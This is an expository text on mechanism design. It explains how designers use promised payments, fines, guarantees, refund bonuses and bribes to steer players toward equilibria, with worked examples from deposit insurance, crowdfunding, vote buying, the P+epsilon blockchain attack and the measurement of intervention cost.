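Private information can put an equilibrium out of reach at any price, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's earlier example, where player 1's right move depends on a private signal. The designer wants up after the first signal and down after the second. That is already player 1's best plan as long as player 2 also follows the equilibrium, in which player 2 goes right after a certain signal. The difficulty lies in what player 1 would want if player 2 went left instead:

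| Player 1's signal | Payoff from up | Payoff from down | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7 | Up |
| Second | 5 | 4 | Down |

To make the plan dominant, the designer would have to correct both rows with the same pair of payments, *x* for up and *y* for down. The first row requires 0 + x ≥ 7 + y and the second requires 5 + x ≤ 4 + y, but no pair of payments satisfies both. Fines wouldn't help, because only the difference between *x* and *y* matters.

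A designer in this position can accept the equilibrium and hope that the players expect each other to play it. The designer could also try to learn the signals, but would then have to give the players a reason to report them honestly, which is the problem of mechanism design. In some games, though, the designer can learn enough about the signals from the players' moves.

Monderer and Tennenholtz find such a case in VCG auctions, in which each buyer pays for the loss they cause the others. When an auctioneer sells many goods at once, an honest buyer has to state a value for every possible bundle, and 20 goods make more than a million bundles. The buyers can save effort by bidding only on a limited list of bundles. With four goods *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, they might bid only on the pair *ab*, the pair *cd* and all four together. This is an equilibrium if the goods left out of any listed bundle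 also form a listed bundle, and any two listed bundles with no good in common combine into another listed bundle.

Suppose an outsider wants every buyer to bid this way. It doesn't know what the goods are worth to the buyers, but it can see whether a bid has the right form. It promises each buyer a very large sum for bidding in the right form when another buyer doesn't, so it pays nothing if everyone complies.

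A buyer could still lie within the permitted form, and the outsider couldn't tell. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a buyer can't gain by lying if the auction is frugal, meaning it never gives a buyer goods that add nothing to the value of their bid. Buyers who use the permitted form then receive only permitted bundles, and the usual reason for honesty in a VCG auction applies to those. In an auction that isn't frugal, a buyer who bids honestly for *ab* might receive only *ab* and gain 1, when a false bid would have won *c* as well and raised the gain to 1.1.

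### Making the players pay one another

A planner who can fine players as well as pay them can implement even mutual cooperation for free. In *Fair, Individually Rational and Cheap Adjustment*, Polevoy and Dziubiński (2022) require the payments to sum to zero in every cell of the payoff table, so the planner never spends anything, whatever the players do. In their two-player scheme, a player who departs alone from the desired profile pays the player who sticks to it. No money changes hands if both stick to it or both depart.

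In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone defector has to pay the cooperator more than 2. With a transfer of 2.5, the payoffs are:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Player 1: defect | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now strictly better whatever the other player does. Both players cooperate and keep their original payoffs of 3, whereas a designer who could only pay players would have spent 4. Polevoy and Dziubiński prove that, for two players, no other scheme with the same properties has smaller total transfers across the whole table.

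They call the scheme individually rational because a player who does what the planner wants never has to pay, and because each player's payments and receipts balance over the whole table. This doesn't guarantee that the players are better off than without the scheme. A planner could use it to put both of the earlier customers on the fast provider by making a customer who leaves alone pay the other 1.5. The customers would then get 3 each, or 6 in total, when they could have had 10 in total by splitting. In Polevoy and Dziubiński's example, a city uses tolls and subsidies to get families to enrol their children at the nearest school. A family that preferred another school may lose from the scheme even if it never pays a toll. The planner also needs the power to collect tolls, which Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer lacks.

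### What happens when the assumptions fail

These results depend on what the designer can observe. If it learns only whether the two customers collided, and not on which provider, no payments can make the slow provider dominant for customer 2. If customer 1 is on fast, customer 2 avoids a collision by choosing slow, so the payment for colliding may exceed the payment for splitting by at most 1. If customer 1 is on slow, customer 2 causes a collision by choosing slow, so the payment for colliding must exceed the payment for splitting by at least 4.

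The designer can avoid this problem with a slightly stronger assumption, that customer 2 can predict what customer 1 will do. It promises customer 1 a payment of 2 after any collision and promises customer 2 nothing. Fast then gives customer 1 at least 5 and slow gives 4, so customer 1 chooses fast. Customer 2 predicts this and chooses slow, and the designer again pays nothing. If the designer sees each player's choice but can't tie one player's payment to another's choice, Polevoy and Dziubiński suggest making the payment for each action large enough to work whatever the other players choose. In the two-provider game, this means returning to the flat bonuses, which the designer has to pay. Designers who see only results that depend partly on luck face a harder problem (see "Paying for results when actions are hidden").

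The players must also believe the promise, though not always completely. Suppose the customers care about their average gains and think the designer may default. With promises of 10, customer 1 still prefers fast in every case if the chance of payment is at least 10%, and customer 2 prefers slow if it is at least 40%. With a promise of 4, customer 2 would have to be certain of payment. A larger promise can therefore make up for some doubt, unless its size itself creates doubt. The designer can remove the doubt by giving the money to a third party in advance, but must then tie up 10 for a promise it never expects to pay.

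Large promises are expensive when players make mistakes. If each customer picks the wrong provider 5% of the time, independently of the other, they collide 9.5% of the time. Promises of 10 then cost the designer 0.95 on average, and promises of 1 and 4 cost about 0.24. Polevoy and Dziubiński's planner avoids this cost because its payments sum to zero in every cell. In *Safe Implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2023) require, more generally, that the outcome remain acceptable when players deviate, by mistake or for some other reason.

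Large promises also give the customers a reason to collude, a possibility that Eidenbenz and colleagues explicitly assume away. With promises of 10, the customers together get 16 if both choose fast, and only 10 if they split. They could agree to collide, with customer 1 passing on 4 of the payment, and end up with 9 and 7 at the designer's expense. The designer can prevent this by keeping each promise smaller than the customers' joint loss from the collision that triggers it. That loss is 4 on the fast provider and 6 on the slow one, so promises of 2 and 5 remove the reason to collude and still make the intended choices dominant. This fix is unavailable when the designer wants an outcome that is bad for the players as a group. The two robbers would both gain from an enforceable agreement to stay silent, and the commander relies on their inability to make one.

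A rival designer can exploit large promises too. Suppose the first designer has promised 10 for each collision, and a rival wants both customers on the fast provider. The rival offers customer 2 a payment of 1.5 to join customer 1 there, which raises customer 2's payoff to 4.5, compared with 4 on the slow provider. Customer 1 still chooses the fast provider, so the rival pays 1.5 and the first designer has to pay 10. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave collusion, failures and competing designers as open problems.

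A mistake about payoffs can have the same effect. Suppose the designer believes a customer alone on the slow provider gains 4, but the true figure is 2.5. Customer 1 still chooses fast because of the promise of 10, and customer 2 now does better by joining them and getting 3. The designer then has to pay 10 instead of nothing. Paying customer 2 an extra 1 when the two split would have prevented this, at a cost of 1.

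A planner who doesn't know the players' payoffs spends less if it can fine as well as reward. Polevoy and Dziubiński's planner needs only an upper bound on how much a player could gain or lose by switching strategy. It sets the transfer above that bound, and nobody pays it if everyone complies. If the planner knows only the average of the bound, it can still succeed with high probability. If the most that a player could gain by switching averages 2, for instance, the chance that it reaches 40 is at most 5%, so a transfer of 40 sways that player at least 95% of the time. Polevoy and Dziubiński report that no scheme can keep all the properties they require if it first asks players for their payoffs, even when there are only two players.

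Weak dominance may not be enough to change the choice of a player who is sure of what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma with a bonus of exactly 2, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate gets 5 either way, and so may defect. Chen and colleagues note that results for weak dominance usually carry over to strict dominance. In this game, the designer can break the tie by adding the smallest available coin to each player's bonus, which brings the bill to 4 plus two coins. The original two-provider promises need no addition, because each customer strictly prefers their own side of the split. The police commander, however, would have to take at least a day off each sentence, because a robber who is certain that the accomplice will confess gains nothing by confessing too.

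## Guarantees, refund bonuses and conditional bribes

Governments, banks and fundraisers also promise payments that they hope never to make. They usually do this when a group would do well if everyone took part, but each person holds back for fear that the others will. A guarantee that removes this fear can cost nothing, but only while the guarantor can pay and has judged the group correctly.

### Insurance for early adopters

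Suppose ten offices can each buy a telephone for 6, and each buyer gains 1 for every other office that has one. If all ten buy, each ends up 3 ahead, but an office that buys alone loses 6. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which every office buys and one in which none does.

In *Adoption externalities as public goods*, Dybvig and Spatt (1983) proposed ways a government could help in such cases, including insuring adopters against low adoption. In this example, the government could promise every buyer 1 for each office that doesn't buy. A buyer then gains 3 whatever the others do, so all ten buy and the government pays nothing. The most it could owe is 25, if exactly five offices bought.

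A plain discount would cost more. In his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, Dybvig (2022) contrasts the insurance with Jeffrey Rohlfs's earlier proposal to give early adopters a lower price. If the offices decided one after another, and each counted only on those already connected, the first would need a discount of 6, the second 5, and so on down to 1 for the sixth. The discounts would total 21, plus a few coins to break ties.

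Insurance won't get an office to join if it would lose even with everyone else connected. Suppose an eleventh office gains only 0.5 from each connection. With ten others connected, it would lose 1 by buying a telephone, although its telephone would be worth 1 to each of them. To get this office to join, the government has to pay it at least 1, even if everyone else joins (see "What happens when people are paid to change").

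Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, points out that the insurance also stops being free when the government doesn't know how many offices would buy in the good equilibrium. Suppose each of the original ten has a 10% chance of having no use for a telephone, and only the office itself knows. The government then has to pay on its promise of 1 per missing buyer about 65% of the time, and the promise costs it 8.1 on average. Park shows that an organiser can still break even on average by charging each buyer a fixed fee and splitting a fixed prize among them. With a fee of 3 and a prize of 27, an office that can use a telephone gains at least 0.4 however many others buy, because each buyer's share of the prize is larger when there are fewer buyers. Nine offices buy on average, so the fees cover the prize on average, but the organiser loses 3 in a year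 when only eight can use a telephone.

### Deposit insurance

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a similar problem among bank depositors. Suppose 100 people each deposit 100, and the bank lends it all out. A loan of 100 returns 100 if the bank calls it in early and 150 if the bank waits. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, but they can't prove it. The bank promises 120 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share what is left. If only the 25 withdraw, they take 3,000, the other 7,000 grows to 10,500, and the 75 who wait get 140 each.

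If everybody tries to withdraw, the bank owes 12,000 but can raise only 10,000. The first 83 people in the queue get 120 each, the next gets 40, and the last 16 get nothing. Anyone who expects this is better off joining the queue, since waiting would leave them with nothing, and so the bank fails even though every loan was sound.

Under deposit insurance, the government promises 120 to everyone who withdraws. In a full run it would have to raise 2,000. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the government can tax people who have already withdrawn, which a bank can't do, and put any money it doesn't need for withdrawals back into the bank. With these numbers, people who join a run end up with 100 after tax, and anyone who waits gets 150. So nobody who can wait joins a run, and if the number of early withdrawals is predictable, the government never collects the tax.

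A private insurer has no power to tax, so it would need 2,000 in reserve to make the same promise. In 1985 a fraud at a securities dealer ruined Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati, and the losses exceeded everything in the private fund that insured it. Depositors then ran on other institutions that relied on the same fund, and Ohio's governor temporarily closed about 70 of them.

Banks can themselves prevent runs by stopping payouts after a set number of withdrawals. In the example, closing the counter after 25 withdrawals would remove any reason to run. But if 30 people really needed their money, five would go without. Dybvig adds that depositors who expect the counter to close may rush to withdraw before it does.

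Central bank lending can help too, but it depends on the central bank's judgement at the time, and depositors who doubt that it will lend have a reason to run. Diamond and Dybvig blame the Federal Reserve for lending too little in the 1930s. Partial insurance also leaves depositors above the insured limit with a reason to run. When Continental Illinois got into trouble in 1984, those depositors ran, and regulators then covered most of them anyway. Dybvig complains that the regulators bore the cost of full insurance but got only part of the benefit. The same thing happened at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in 2023. Regulators protected all the deposits, estimated that covering the uninsured ones cost about $16 billion, and charged other banks for it.

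The model deliberately leaves out the risk of real loans, and insured depositors have little reason to care how risky their bank's loans are. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. Safe loans would return 104, leaving the owners 4. Risky loans would return 130 or 60 with equal chances, an average of only 95. The owners would make 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 15, so they prefer the risky loans. The insurer would lose 20 on average. Without insurance, depositors who understood this would demand more interest or take their money elsewhere. Diamond and Dybvig therefore expected insurance to need regulation as well, and thought an insurer could still punish a failed bank's owners and managers.

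They also warned that banks which expect a rescue have a reason to take the same risk at the same time, such as funding long-term loans with short-term deposits, because the government will then have to rescue them all. American savings and loan associations had already taken this risk, partly because the law had steered them into long fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose around 1980, many became insolvent, but deposit insurance let them keep attracting money and gambling with it. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995, their insurer went bankrupt, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

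Dybvig concedes that real bank runs don't look much like the model's simple equilibria. But he sees its bad equilibrium in 2008, when investors ran on money market funds and on the market for short-term loans between financial firms.

### The European Central Bank's pledge

In 2012 investors doubted that Italy and Spain would repay their debts in euros. They demanded higher interest, which made repayment harder and gave other investors more reason to doubt. On 26 July the president of the European Central Bank, Mario Draghi, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank set out the terms of a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions. It would buy a country's bonds with one to three years left to run, with no limit set in advance, if the country accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme.

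An investor who can sell to the ECB has less to fear from other investors selling. The economists Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza used market movements around the announcements to estimate that the pledge lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about 2 percentage points. German and French yields of the same maturity hardly moved. Over the next decade, the ECB bought no bonds under the programme.

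The ECB bought government bonds on a huge scale under other programmes from 2015, so the pledge wasn't the only reason yields were low after that. But the fall in 2012 came years before those purchases. The ECB also had an advantage over Ohio's insurance fund, because it can create the euros it promises. The pledge was weaker legally and politically. Opponents in Germany argued that the programme exceeded the ECB's powers, and the European Court of Justice didn't settle the point in the ECB's favour until 2015. The conditions attached to the pledge were meant to discourage governments from taking advantage of a guaranteed buyer to borrow more, but they also gave investors reason to wonder whether a country would qualify in time.

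### Refund bonuses

Crowdfunding sites often return people's money if a project misses its funding target. Economists call this an assurance contract. It protects donors from paying for a project that can't be completed, but if they expect the campaign to fail, they have no reason to pledge. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, suggested that if the campaign fails, the entrepreneur should also pay a bonus to everyone who pledged.

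Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a project that is worth $100 to each person and requires a pledge of $80. Suppose there are ten residents, all ten must pledge for the project to go ahead, and those who pledge get a refund plus a $5 bonus if it doesn't. A resident who expects the other nine to pledge gains $20 by joining them and nothing by refusing. One who expects somebody else to refuse gains $5 by pledging. Each resident therefore does better by pledging, whatever the others do. If the project costs $700, the entrepreneur makes $100 and pays no bonuses.

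This depends on every pledge being necessary. If nine were enough, a resident who expected nine others to pledge would rather keep the $80 and enjoy the project for free. In equilibria where nobody randomises, exactly nine people still pledge, but nothing determines who gets the project for free. Tabarrok notes that the difficulty disappears if the entrepreneur can keep non-payers out, as with a toll bridge.

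Requiring everyone's consent becomes hopeless in a large group. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, proves this more generally for offers that depend on everybody's reply, assuming that a few replies get lost. With 1,000 residents and a 1% chance of losing each pledge, all 1,000 pledges would arrive less than once in 20,000 attempts. The entrepreneur could require only 990, but a resident's own pledge would then decide the outcome only about one time in eight. Even if everyone else pledged, that resident would need a bonus of more than $80 not to free ride, and the entrepreneur would owe the bonuses about 42% of the time.

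Tabarrok also considers people who privately value the project at different amounts. If those values are spread evenly from zero upwards, the project costs nothing to produce and the group is large, the most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* is pessimistic about such contracts for much the same reason: it's hard to find many people who all value something above a known minimum.

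Laboratory results are more encouraging, though the bonuses do get paid. In the first experiment, Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, found that people responded to the bonuses broadly as the theory predicts, but with systematic deviations. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, then gave groups of ten students two minutes to raise 300 for a project while watching the pledges come in. Each student was told privately what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and every project was worth more to the group than it cost. Some campaigns offered a bonus of 20% on every pledge, and others only on pledges made in the first minute.

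| Bonus offered | Campaigns that reached the target | Average bonuses paid per campaign | Fundraiser's average profit if the project costs 273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 0 | 15.4 |
| 20% at any time | 60.5% | 21.4 | 3.1 |
| 20% in the first minute | 67.0% | 12.8 | 16.4 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, and the difference between the two rates could be chance. The bonuses differed more clearly in cost. When a bonus was available throughout, students tended to wait for one another. Nearly all those campaigns reached the point where one person would have found it worthwhile to pledge the rest, but typically with only ten seconds left. The early bonus led students to pledge sooner and roughly paid for itself. If the project cost 250, the early bonus raised the fundraiser's profit from 25.4 to 31.8, while the bonus available throughout reduced it to 17.0.

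A real fundraiser might do worse, because some real projects aren't worth funding and the fundraiser would have to pay bonuses on those more often. That risk could help donors judge projects. The Mercatus Center's *Signaling Quality* argues that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses, so investors can learn something about a project from the offer, and it reports supporting evidence from an experiment.

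The same three economists also tested the bonus on land assembly, where a developer needs several owners to sell and each would rather hold out for more. In their experiment, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), owners who agreed to sell got a bonus if too few others agreed. In the second half of the sessions, sales were 35% higher than without the bonus, and nearly twice as many projects got enough sellers.

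### Bribes for decisive votes

In theory, an outsider can use the same kind of promise to make a committee vote against its own interests. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that this can cost the outsider nothing if the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

Suppose three members vote by majority on a proposal that would cost each of them 10. A lobbyist promises each member 11 for voting yes, but only if the proposal would have failed without that vote. When the other two members disagree, voting yes gives 1 (11 less 10) and voting no gives 0. When the other two agree, the third vote changes nothing. Voting yes is therefore dominant, and the proposal passes 3–0. Because no single vote was decisive, the lobbyist owes nothing, and each member loses 10. As with the two bank robbers, the bad outcome could be brought about without paying anything because it was already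 an equilibrium.

Dal Bó then considers secrecy as a way for a committee to protect itself. If the lobbyist sees only the number of yes votes, it can't single out the decisive ones. Paying whenever the count is exactly two would give each member a reason to vote no when both the others vote yes. To make voting yes the dominant strategy for two of the members, the lobbyist has to promise each of them more than 10 whenever the proposal passes, so the result that was free now costs just over 20. This assumes that members can't prove how they voted, for instance with a photograph of the ballot.

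Making votes public, so that members have to answer for them, can also help. Suppose a member who votes yes loses 2 in reputation whatever the outcome. A member whose vote won't matter will then vote no unless the lobbyist pays at least 2, so the lobbyist has to pay even when it gets the outcome it wants. Secret voting would stop the lobbyist from seeing how members voted, but it would also remove the loss of reputation, so which is better depends on how much members care about their reputations.

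An opponent could make a counter-offer of 12 for each decisive no vote. Voting no would become dominant, and after a 0–3 defeat the opponent would owe nothing either. The outcome would then depend on who could credibly promise more, and the opponent starts 10 ahead on each vote because the members already dislike the proposal. The members could agree among themselves to vote no, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement, since each still has a reason to break it. Even coordination isn't always enough to defeat the buyer. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* studies a buyer who expects the bribed members to coordinate on whatever equilibrium suits them best. By bribing more members than it needs, the buyer makes each one less likely to be decisive, and so willing to accept a smaller bribe.

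### The P + epsilon attack

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe of this kind that Andrew Miller devised against SchellingCoin, a proposed system for getting facts about the outside world onto a blockchain. Participants vote on the answer to a question, and those who vote with the majority get a reward, P. The system has no independent way to check the answer, so it relies on people voting honestly because they expect everyone else to.

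An attacker who wants the false answer to win promises slightly more than P to anyone who votes for it, payable only if the true answer wins. With a reward of 10 and a bribe of 11, a voter's payoffs are:

| | Most others vote true | Most others vote false |
|---|---|---|
| Vote true | 10 | 0 |
| Vote false | 11 | 10 |

Voting false is now the dominant strategy. If everyone does it, the false answer wins, the system pays the rewards, and the attacker pays nothing. To make the promise credible, the attacker can lock the money into a smart contract. With 1,000 voters, the attacker needs to lock up about 5,500, enough to pay 11 each to as many as 499 people, the most who could vote false and still lose.

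A counter-offer is more expensive here than in the committee. The attacker's bribe must be paid when the truth wins, so a defender has to outbid it in that outcome. To make honesty dominant again, the defender must pay every honest voter more than 1 when the truth wins, over 1,000 in total, and also promise each of them more than 10 in case it loses. The attacker can then raise its bribe.

Voters who trusted one another could profit at the attacker's expense. If 501 voted true and 499 voted false, the truth would win and the attacker would owe 5,489. The voters would collect 10,499 in total, compared with 10,000 if all had voted honestly. But those who voted false would get 11 each and those who voted true only 10, so everyone would want to be among the 499. If just one more voter switched to false, the vote would be tied.

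## Ways to measure the cost of an intervention

Monderer and Tennenholtz define the price of an outcome as what the designer pays when everyone does as intended (see "Promises that need not be paid"). This leaves out the money the designer must have ready, the work of changing the payoffs and any harm to the players. Other measures cover these, and they can give very different results. The game by Eidenbenz and colleagues about two bank robbers is a good test case. Each robber faces at most four years in prison, and the payoff is the number of those years avoided.

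| | Robber 2: silent | Robber 2: testifies | Robber 2: confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber 1: silent | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Robber 1: testifies | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robber 1: confesses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Testifying is the dominant strategy, so if nobody interferes, both robbers testify and save one year each. The police commander wants both to confess and makes the offer described earlier. The robbers' boss, Al Capone, wants both to stay silent. If he intervenes instead of the police, he promises each robber money worth one year in prison if both stay silent. If one stays silent and the other testifies, the silent one gets money worth two years.

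If the accomplice stays silent, silence and testifying are now both worth 4. If the accomplice testifies, silence is worth 2 and testifying is worth 1. Silence is therefore dominant. The table shows the total that Capone or the commander would owe in each outcome.

| Outcome | Robbers' total before payments | Capone owes | Police owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| One silent, one testifies | 4 | 2 | 0 |
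| Both testify | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One confesses, one silent | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| One confesses, one testifies | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both confess | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the designer might have to pay

Write V(x) for the designer's total payment to all players in outcome *x*. The largest promise is the highest V(x) anywhere in the game, including outcomes that nobody expects:

> largest promise = max V(x) over all outcomes *x*

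One measure of cost is the reserve the designer needs for the players to believe it will pay whatever happens. Capone needs a reserve of 2 and the police need 5. A designer who has to deposit the money in advance loses the interest on it, even if it gets the whole deposit back.

The worst-case cost ignores outcomes that the promises have ruled out. Let X*(V) be the outcomes that can still occur when every player avoids dominated strategies in the modified game. Then:

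> worst-case cost of V = max V(x) over *x* in X*(V)
> uniform cost of V = average of V(x) over *x* in X*(V)

Both measure the designer's own spending. The price defined earlier is the lowest worst-case cost of implementing a set of outcomes. In the robbers example, each offer leaves only one possible outcome, so both measures equal 2 for Capone and 0 for the police.

The worst-case cost and the uniform cost can differ when several outcomes remain possible. In the two-customer example, suppose the designer wants customer 1 to choose the fast provider but leaves customer 2 free to choose. It promises customer 1 a payment of 1 if both choose fast. Fast is now dominant for customer 1, while customer 2 still has no dominant strategy. The designer pays 1 if both choose fast and nothing otherwise, so the worst-case cost is 1 and the uniform cost is 0.5. If customer 2 works out what customer 1 will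 do, the designer pays nothing.

Eidenbenz and colleagues call an implementation exact if it leaves every outcome in the target set possible, as this one does. A designer willing to restrict customer 2 could add the earlier promise of 4 and would then be certain to pay nothing.

The uniform measure suits players who know only their own payoffs and might choose any undominated strategy. It also suits a designer who is willing to risk a large payment if the average is low. But giving every strategy the same probability is arbitrary. If customer 2 could book the fast provider by phone or online, and the designer counted these as separate strategies, the uniform cost would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 although nothing important had changed.

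### Why four outcomes can be cheaper than one

A designer can save money by accepting any of several outcomes. In the following example from *Manipulation in Games*, by Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, the designer wants player 1 to choose C or D and player 2 to choose W or X.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 0 | 11, 9 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| B | 11, 9 | 20, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
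| C | 19, 10 | 10, 19 | 9, 11 | 0, 20 |
| D | 10, 19 | 19, 10 | 0, 20 | 9, 11 |

Implementing only (C, W) costs 11. Player 1 could gain 1 by switching to A, and player 2 could gain 10 by switching to Z, so the designer has to make up both amounts. By symmetry, each of the other three target outcomes also costs 11.

To implement all four outcomes together, the designer pays each player only 1 in any of them. C then gives player 1 at least as much as A against both W and X, and D gives at least as much as B. For player 2, W now matches Y and X matches Z. The designer breaks the ties by promising each player a large payment if the other leaves the target set. The designer pays 2 in total whichever of the four outcomes occurs.

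The designer saves money by letting the players move around within the set. At (C, W), player 2 would gain 10 by switching to Z and 9 by switching to X. A designer who also accepts X has to add only 1 to make X match Z.

### Leverage

Low cost doesn't make an intervention worthwhile, since the result may be worth even less. Eidenbenz and colleagues therefore define leverage, which subtracts the designer's payments from the improvement in the players' total payoff. Let U(x) be that total before any payments. For a target set O:

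> lev(O) = max over V of { min over *z* in X*(V) of [U(z) − V(z)] } − max over *x* in X* of U(x)

V ranges over the promises that implement O, and X* contains the outcomes possible without promises. The leverage is lev(O), or zero if lev(O) is negative, because the designer can always do nothing. Capone raises the robbers' total from 2 to 6 and pays 2, so the leverage of silence is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2.

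In the game with four target outcomes, the players originally choose among outcomes worth 20 in total, and each target outcome is worth 29. Implementing the set costs the designer 2, so its leverage is 29 − 2 − 20 = 7. Implementing any one of the four alone has no leverage, because the designer would spend 11 to gain 9.

A malicious designer wants the players' total to be as low as possible. The definition becomes:

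> mlev(O) = min over *x* in X* of U(x) − min over V of { max over *z* in X*(V) of [U(z) + 2V(z)] }

Again, a negative result counts as zero. The payment appears twice because a malicious designer loses the money and the players it wanted to harm receive it. When the police get both robbers to confess, the police pay nothing and the robbers' total payoff falls from 2 to 0, so the malicious leverage is 2.

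Suppose the police wanted robber 1 to confess and robber 2 to testify. They would have to give robber 1 a year off, because testifying would have saved robber 1 a year. The robbers' total would fall from 2 to 0 before counting the year off, and to 1 after counting it. The police would have given up 1 to reduce the robbers' total by 1, so the malicious leverage is 2 − (0 + 2 × 1) = 0.

These definitions are deliberately cautious, because they compare the worst possible result of the intervention with the best result the designer could hope for without it. In the two-provider game, the customers could split up and gain 10 without the promises, so promises that guarantee this result for free have a leverage of zero. This seems too harsh, because without them the customers might both choose the same provider.

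Uniform leverage replaces both extremes with averages. The four outcomes of the two-provider game are worth 6, 10, 10 and 4 to the customers together, an average of 7.5, so the free promises have a uniform leverage of 2.5. Eidenbenz and colleagues prove that uniform leverage is never lower than the cautious kind.

### Transfers and resource costs

Leverage counts Capone's payments as a loss, but the robbers keep the money. Their total, including the payments, rises by 6, from 2 to 8, while Capone loses 2, so the three of them together gain 4. If Capone cares about the robbers' money as much as his own, the intervention is worth 4 to him, twice its leverage.

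Economists call a payment like Capone's a transfer, because it moves money from one person to another without using anything up. A resource cost does use something up, such as labour, materials or time. If delivering Capone's money took work worth 0.5, the gang would gain 3.5 instead of 4.

Confession has a cost even though the police make no concessions, because the robbers spend two more years in prison between them. Nobody else gains those years, and the state has to guard and feed the robbers while they serve them. The economist Gary Becker compared fines with imprisonment on these grounds in 1968. A fine takes money from the offender that the rest of society can use, whereas prison is costly to both the offender and society.

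Which costs to count depends on the decision. An agency with a fixed budget has to count transfers as well as resource costs, because it can't spend the same money twice. A government weighing up an intervention's effect on everyone should let the transfers cancel and count the resource costs, along with the harm done by raising the money through taxes (see "What happens when people are paid to change"). It may also care who gains. Few governments would see no cost in a subsidy that takes 100 from poor taxpayers and gives 100 to rich ones, even though it uses up few resources.

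### One-time and per-play costs

*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cost of changing payoffs from the cost incurred once the change is in place. It studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number describes each outcome. Leverage is not a useful measure in these games, because the players' total payoff never changes.

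Let R° be the original table of payoffs to player 1 and R the modified one. The one-time cost adds up all the changes:

> one-time cost = Σ |Rᵢⱼ − R°ᵢⱼ| over all cells *i*, *j*

This is a resource cost to the designer, for the effort of rewriting a published table. The per-play cost, which Wu and colleagues call the "forever cost", weights each change by how often the players reach that cell. If player 1 chooses row *i* with probability pᵢ and player 2 chooses column *j* with probability qⱼ:

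> per-play cost = Σ pᵢqⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − R°ᵢⱼ| over all cells *i*, *j*

In their example, two companies bottle water from the same spring, and each can pollute it or keep it clean. The row company has a filter that can handle one polluter but not two, and the column company has no filter. If exactly one company pollutes, only the row company can sell good water, so it takes the whole market. Otherwise they share the market equally. The numbers below are the row company's advantage.

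| | Column company pollutes | Column company stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| Row company pollutes | 0 | 1 |
| Row company stays clean | 1 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, each company pollutes half the time. The row company pollutes to spoil its rival's water, and the column company pollutes to overwhelm the filter.

A government could fine any polluter slightly more than 1 and give the money to the other company. If both pollute, the fines cancel. The only equilibrium is then for both companies to stay clean. This changes two cells, so with a fine of 1.01 the one-time cost is 2.02. The government could halve that cost by fining only the row company, and only when it pollutes alone. The column company then stays clean because polluting would give its rival the whole market. Under either scheme the per-play cost is zero, because neither company pollutes or pays a fine. Neither measure accounts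 for the possible unfairness of fining only one company.

When the designer wants players to keep choosing at random, some of the outcomes whose payoffs were changed will usually occur. In a simple form of the finger game Morra, each player shows one or two fingers. Player 1 wins the total if it is even and loses it if it is odd. In equilibrium, each player shows one finger with probability 7/12, and player 1 loses an average of 1/12 of a point per round.

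Wu and colleagues make the game fair without changing how the players should play. They raise player 1's prize for two single fingers from 2 to 2.04 and cut the loss for an odd total from 3 to 2.86. The one-time cost is 0.32, and the per-play cost is about 0.08. Any fair version with the same equilibrium must cost at least a twelfth per play, because player 1's average payoff has to rise by that much. The one-time cost is the relevant measure for a publisher printing new rules. The per-play cost matters more to a host who has to cover the difference in every round, since the host would have spent more than 0.32 after four rounds.

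The per-play figure applies only once the players have settled into the new equilibrium. Payments while they are still learning need a separate budget (see "Steering players who learn, when payoffs are unknown").

### Subsidies as a share of the best network's cost

Amounts like 2 or 11 mean little without knowing the size of the project. For shared networks, Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues (2011), in *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies*, measure the subsidy as a share of what the cheapest network costs to build:

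> subsidy share = total subsidy ÷ total cost of the links in the cheapest network

Suppose houses A, B and C stand in a row leading away from a telephone exchange. Cables from the exchange to A, from A to B and from B to C cost 6 each. C could also run its own cable to the exchange for 7. Households that share a cable split its cost equally.

The cheapest network is the row, which costs 18. But C would pay 6 for the last cable, 3 for the middle one and 2 for the first, or 11 in all. C would rather pay 7 for its own cable, which would raise the cost of the network to 19.

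A subsidy of 4 on the last cable lowers C's bill to 7, which removes the reason to leave. The subsidy share is 4/18, or 22%. Subsidising the last cable is best because C gets the whole benefit, but would get only a third of any subsidy on the first. If the authority could only pay for whole cables, it would have to spend 6 on the last one, a share of 33%.

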